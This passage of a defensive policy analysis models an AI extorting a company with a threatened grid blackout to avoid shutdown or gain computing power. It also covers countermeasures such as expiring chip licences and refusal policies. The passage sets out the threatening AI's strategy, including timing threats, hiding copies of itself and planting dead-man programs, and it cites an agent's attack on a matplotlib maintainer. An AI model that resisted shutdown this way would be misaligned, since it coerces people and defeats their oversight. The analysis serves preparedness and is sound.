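A₁ is the rising side's chance of winning a fight now, and A₂ is its chance from the next period onwards. K is the harm a fight would do to the declining side, and d is how much each side values the next period compared with this one. In the grid case, the AI is the rising side and the fight is an attempted shutdown. The AI wins if it survives and gets its way.

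The table sets d at 0.9 and the AI's present chance of winning at 10%. These numbers are invented. "Everything at stake" means the present and future value of whatever the two sides are disputing.

| The AI's later chance of winning | The company does better to act now if a fight would cost less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | It never does better |
| 12% | 8% of everything at stake |
| 15% | 35% of everything at stake |
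| 20% | 80% of everything at stake |

A fairly small rise in the AI's chances can therefore justify a fight with very heavy losses. In the model, the rise is certain and permanent, which makes the case for acting now look stronger than it usually would be.

Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI. He expects AIs to gain power as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AIs help to improve other AIs. So people can't trust an AI to keep a bargain it made when it was weaker. He thinks an agreement about an off switch would be especially difficult, because whoever controls the switch gains power over the other side. Giving an AI the right to improve itself raises the same problem, since even a limited right gives it some extra power.

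Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism can cause both preventive wars and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. Computing power is one of those things, so the company refuses to leave a growing AI running for much the same reason that it refuses to give the AI 500 machines.

The earlier compliance sum shows how growth could change the company's answer. In the deterrent case, complying bought safety worth 5 at a full cost of 1.5, because the chance of a further demand, q, was only 0.1. Suppose the company now expects that the AI will almost certainly return with a further demand, so that q is 0.9. The cost of complying becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, while the safety it buys is still worth 5. The company refuses even to leave the AI running. With these numbers, it changes its mind when q passes 0.8. (All of q counts here, because shutting down an AI that has no copies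 would end its demands.)

This is a serious objection to treating "leave me running" as an easy demand, but it applies to some AIs more than others. Goldstein writes about AIs in general, with roughly human-level power, and assumes both sides are rational. A single AI with a fixed number of machines does not become more capable just by staying on, but it may if it learns from its work, receives better tools or uses the time to break into other systems. The assessor needs to know which of these is possible.

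Fearon notes that a rising side can sometimes avoid a fight by giving up some of its new strength. An AI could offer to run on a fixed number of machines and receive no further training. The company could enforce much of that itself, so it would not have to rely entirely on the AI's word. If the AI demands to be left running but rejects any such limit, the company should treat this as a demand to be allowed to grow stronger.

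### A foothold that does not last

Once an AI reveals its foothold, the operator's engineers will start looking for it, as defenders have done with human intruders. The foothold is therefore likely to become less useful, unlike a minefield, which can deter an army for years.

Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but explaining how it planned to win could have made the plan less likely to work.

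Suppose that, after the AI reveals its foothold, the operator has a 10% chance of closing it each day. The foothold then has a 48% chance of surviving a week and a 4% chance of surviving 30 days. If the danger of a blackout falls in proportion, so does the safety that the company would gain by complying.

With the numbers from the compliance calculation and q back at 0.1, the deterrent threat works for 11 days. The compellent threat with the better assurance, where complying meant giving up 3 for safety worth 3.6, works for only one day, so an AI that wanted machines would have to get them almost at once. The 10% daily decline is a guess, and the real figure could be much lower, since some industrial equipment takes months to repair or replace. The AI might also open new footholds as the operator closed old ones.

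An AI in this position has reason either to say nothing or to make a demand that the company can meet quickly. Silence protects its foothold, but a threat that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so the AI would prefer to make its threat just before the company commits to a shutdown. If it waits until the company has set the shutdown timer, it will have to demand that somebody cancel the timer.

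### Commitments, and AIs that do not calculate

The expectations so far assume that an AI would find it as hard as a state does to make its threats and promises believable. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AIs might be much better at this. They could let others inspect copies of themselves, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out an agreement. If an AI could prove that it would cause a blackout if its demand was refused and would stop if the demand was met, it would have much less reason to prefer deterrence to compellence.

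Clifton also gives reasons for doubt. AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can make themselves open to inspection, and some may be too complex for anyone to check. An AI like the one in the grid case would probably find it easier to automate a blackout than to prove that it would leave the grid alone afterwards. A better ability to commit might then strengthen its threats more than its promises.

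Strong commitments could also cause a blackout that neither side wanted. This could happen if the company adopts a firm rule never to give in and the AI installs a program that it cannot cancel, each before learning what the other has done. Clifton points out that being good at making commitments does not remove this danger.

If an AI can predict people much better than they can predict it, this could help the people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports the argument that such an AI could tell when a commitment to refuse was genuine, and so might see no point in making the threat. This would not help the company if the AI could tell that the company's managers would give in.

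An AI may also not weigh its options this way. Clifton describes preferences that would make an AI more willing to fight, including spite, a taste for risk, and a tendency to keep punishing an opponent rather than accept less than it wanted. Training that rewards an AI for doing better than its rivals could encourage spite, because harming a rival improves the AI's relative score. Such an AI might prefer causing a blackout to accepting a sensible compromise from a company.

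Other AIs may want something specific to their training or current task. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer apparently wanted him to accept its code, a demand that isn't in the ranking. An AI in the grid case might threaten a blackout unless the company published a report the AI had been working on. The company could comply within minutes, but it would first need to find out what was in the report and why the AI wanted it published.

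## How people can prepare for a threat and answer it

An AI that acts to avoid shutdown has an advantage because it keeps running until somebody stops it. People can remove that advantage before the AI makes a threat.

### Permission that expires

Suppose the company's AI shuts down at midnight every Friday unless managers renew its permission to run. To stay on by making threats, the AI would have to compel the managers to renew that permission, rather than deter them from shutting it down. If they are too frightened or divided to act, or can't be reached on Friday night, the AI goes off without anyone having to order a shutdown.

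*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would work this way through "offline licensing", which Kulp and others at RAND proposed in 2024. A licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. The chip measures its own use and, when the licence runs out, shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new one. The provider signs each licence with a secret key so that the chip can detect forgeries.

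*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that a manufacturer or regulator renew the licences periodically. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would control part of the chip's work, which would stop without a recent authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip, yet 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of its area.

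These designs are mainly meant to stop people from using stolen or smuggled chips. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the same idea to AIs and suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from a system that people control. In the grid case, the company owns the machines and could use an ordinary software timer. But an AI that can break into a grid's controls might also be able to change the timer, which is a reason to build the limit into the hardware.

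Expiry changes the baseline only if people actually decide whether to renew. If a clerk has clicked "renew" every Friday for a year, the company will probably renew again unless something interrupts the habit. The AI then only needs people to carry on as before, so a demand to be left alone is deterrence again.

Requiring several people to approve each renewal would help. Petrie suggests shared control of the keys to protect against theft, but it could also protect against threats. If three keyholders each had a 50% chance of giving in and decided independently, all three would give in only one time in eight. In practice, they would face the same blackout and talk to each other, so the chance of all three giving in would be higher.

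### What could go wrong with expiry

Licence expiry could interrupt services that people need. If a hospital relied on an AI that ran on licensed chips, an attacker could stop the AI by cutting off new licences or destroying the keys used to produce them. The chip maker Nvidia called a built-in kill switch "an open invitation for disaster", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

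Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact by another route. But longer licences give less protection. A week-long licence will have three and a half days left on average when a threat arrives at a random moment. A company that wants the AI off sooner has to shut it down in the usual way.

An AI that expects its permission to lapse may also act earlier. Gruetzemacher warns that systems that know people will soon replace them "may take significant risks". A weekly renewal gives the AI a deadline every week, and the simulated nuclear crises suggest that some models become much more aggressive near a deadline. The company could give the AI less to lose by promising to store its files when its permission lapses, so that the lapse need not be final, though the AI might not believe the promise.

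In the worst case, the AI has already left a program in the grid that cuts the power when the AI's signal stops. That program could run on an ordinary industrial computer, which a chip licence would not affect. When the AI's permission expires, the signal stops and the region loses power without anyone at the company acting. Expiry would then help the AI, because the company would have to renew the AI's permission to prevent the blackout. The company should therefore search for such programs before it relies on expiry, and keep a way to extend the permission by a few hours.

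Chips with expiring licences may not be widely available soon. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would still have officials assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including a kill switch. Both can be correct, since officials can assess a mechanism without requiring it.

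### When a threat arrives

An official who receives a threat first has to find out who sent it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which players took the roles of senior American security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was behind it. Players wanted to confront China if China had done it but work closely with China if a rogue AI had, and they could not easily do both.

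The official can then work through five steps.

**1. Establishing what the sender demands, and by when.** The official should write down what somebody would have to do to comply, who that person is, and what happens if nobody does anything. The official should question the AI's wording and deadline before copying them into the first briefing. The AI may have chosen noon on Friday to rush the company, while the real deadline is set by the company's own shutdown timer. The official should also discuss the threat on a channel the AI cannot read. Players in one of the RAND exercises realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications.

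**2. Asking what compliance would end.** Handing over 500 machines might end Friday's threat, the AI's access to the grid, or neither. The official should ask the AI what it is offering to end and how the grid operator could check. The usual mistake is to treat the absence of a blackout as proof that the danger is over, when the AI may still have access. Even a detailed answer cannot rule out that the AI has another way into the grid.

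**3. Officials can separate the concessions they can reverse from those they cannot.** Postponing a shutdown by a day is reversible if the AI cannot copy itself in the meantime. Giving it an internet connection for ten minutes may not be, even though an engineer can unplug the cable afterwards. Officials can misjudge a concession if they ask only whether they could withdraw it, and not what the AI could do before then. Repeated one-day postponements can also become permanent if nobody has set an end date.

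**4. Restoring services by other means.** Backup generators, manual controls and spare equipment reduce the harm behind the threat. They help most against compellence. With the invented numbers used earlier, the company gave in to a compellent threat that came with a good assurance when the harm was 20, because it had to give up only 3 for safety worth 3.6. If backups cut the harm to 16, the safety is worth only 2.88, and the company refuses. The company would refuse the deterrent threat only if the harm fell below 6.

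Backups can fail if they share a password or a network with the system they replace. Officials can also cause the kind of damage the AI threatens by shutting down more than they need to. Players in all four RAND exercises doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and they wanted to know which ones to disconnect first. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a drastic measure only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

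**5. Watching for a second demand.** A second demand may come from a different sender or sound milder than the first. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide pieces of itself on home computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people relax their precautions. Nobody has reported an AI doing this, but a quiet week is still weak evidence that a threat has ended. The official should name someone to keep watch once everyone else has returned to their normal work.

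These steps take time, and the official may have only an hour. In that case, it makes sense to start restoring services immediately, since that helps no matter who sent the threat or what they want.

### Refusing every time

A company could decide in advance that it will never give in to a threat. If an AI believes the company will keep to this, it has nothing to gain from making a threat and may be shut down for it. The company also avoids having to judge each demand under threat of an outage.

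But the company may want to break its rule when a threat arrives, because five hundred machines are worth far less than the lives that could be lost in a blackout. An AI can work this out too, so it may doubt that the company would refuse. Governments have had the same problem. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said it made no concessions to terrorists, while it secretly sold arms to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon.

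A refusal is more believable if the people under pressure cannot give in. For example, managers who need approval from outside keyholders cannot hand over machines on their own. Good backups also help, because they reduce the harm that could follow a refusal. A public statement that the company never yields helps much less, and has no effect if the AI hasn't seen it.

The rule also has to say what counts as giving in. This is fairly clear for a compellent demand, where giving in means handing over the machines. But suppose the AI writes "do not shut me down" to a company that had no plans to do so. If the company must refuse every threat, it has to shut down an AI it would otherwise have left running. A better rule is to ignore the threatened harm when deciding but consider what the threat reveals about the AI. Whatever the AI demanded, its willingness to black out a region makes it dangerous,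 and that is a good reason to shut it down.

Even a believable refusal will not prevent a blackout if the AI has already installed a program that it cannot cancel.

### Giving in only some of the time

A less absolute policy is to give in with a limited probability, low enough that whoever makes the threat does not gain on average. This resembles a strategy Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If $5 each is fair and the first player asks for $6, the second can accept slightly less than five times in six. The first player then gets less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share.

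The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a successful threat is worth 10 to the AI and a refused one costs it 2, perhaps because the company then restricts what it can do. If y is the chance that the company gives in, the AI gains on average

10 × y − 2 × (1 − y) = 12y − 2.

This is below zero when y is less than one in six, so threatening is not worthwhile. In general, threatening is not worthwhile when y is less than the loss from a refused threat divided by the sum of that loss and the value of success. The value of success is 10 throughout the table.

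| What a refused threat costs the AI | Threatening does not pay if the company gives in less often than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% of the time |
| 2 | 17% of the time |
| 0.5 | 5% of the time |
| 0 | No such limit: any chance of success makes the threat worthwhile |

Some threats will come anyway, for instance from an AI that has misjudged the company. Giving in occasionally prevents some blackouts that would happen if the company never gave in. This advantage is small in the example, because a company that gives in 15% of the time still refuses 17 threats out of 20.

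The policy also depends on guesses about what the AI wants. If success is worth 20 to the AI instead of 10, the limit falls from 17% to 9%. A company that gives in 15% of the time would then be rewarding threats, because the AI would gain an average of 1.3 from each one.

A policy of giving in at random 15% of the time would also be hard to carry out. Somebody would have to draw a random number and accept the result, even if that meant refusing while a hospital was running on its last generator. The managers might be tempted to draw again. Outsiders would see only whether the company gave in, so they could not tell whether it had followed the policy or lost its nerve.

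Both refusal policies are weakest against an AI with nothing to lose. If the AI expects the company to delete it on Friday regardless, it may lose nothing by making a threat that the company refuses. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company gives in is then enough to make the threat worthwhile. The AI might also cause the blackout out of spite, or to frighten the next company into giving in.

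*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", but Gruetzemacher argues that strong backups and believable plans for containment would discourage an AI from trying to take control. That would work only if the AI weighs its chances, though backups limit the damage either way. The company could also give the AI something to lose by promising to store the AI's files only if it causes no harm, but both sides would have reason to doubt such a deal.

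### What emergency plans say about negotiation

Published plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI concentrate on stopping it. In Gruetzemacher's framework, people contain the AI, remove the remaining threat and then recover, with no step for negotiating. Gruetzemacher takes the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, including Schelling's work. Schelling was interested in how each step would affect the other side's decisions, whereas Gruetzemacher uses the ladder mostly to match each measure to the danger and to decide who may authorise it.

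The RAND exercises came closer to the subject. The AI never communicated with the players, who said they needed to understand its motives and psychology to communicate with it. Yet none of the five plans from the exercises was for negotiating with an AI. The plans covered messages to the public, diplomacy with other countries, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during an attack, and rules for engaging new kinds of threat. Those rules could include negotiation, but the players did not develop them that far.

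Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers more extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. These measures would make little sense in the grid case, where the company can still switch the AI off.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. One sign of level 4 is three or more warning behaviours in a single case, such as manipulation, self-preservation and taking resources without permission. An AI that broke into a power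 grid and threatened a blackout to avoid being shut down could show all three before anyone lost power.

Governments have begun to prepare, though unevenly. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that the United States has no federal plan for when an AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

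Without instructions, an official who receives a threat will have to improvise. A plan could at least specify who may speak to the AI, who may make concessions, and which concessions are off limits. It should also treat talking and conceding as separate decisions, because officials can gain time by talking without conceding anything. If the grid operator has a 10% chance of closing the foothold each day, as in the earlier example, five days of talking give the operator a 41% chance of closing it.

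Talking to the AI is risky because it may be very persuasive. Gruetzemacher expects that even a contained AI might use persuasion and deception against the people trying to remove it. The people who talk to the AI should therefore not be able to renew its permission to run.
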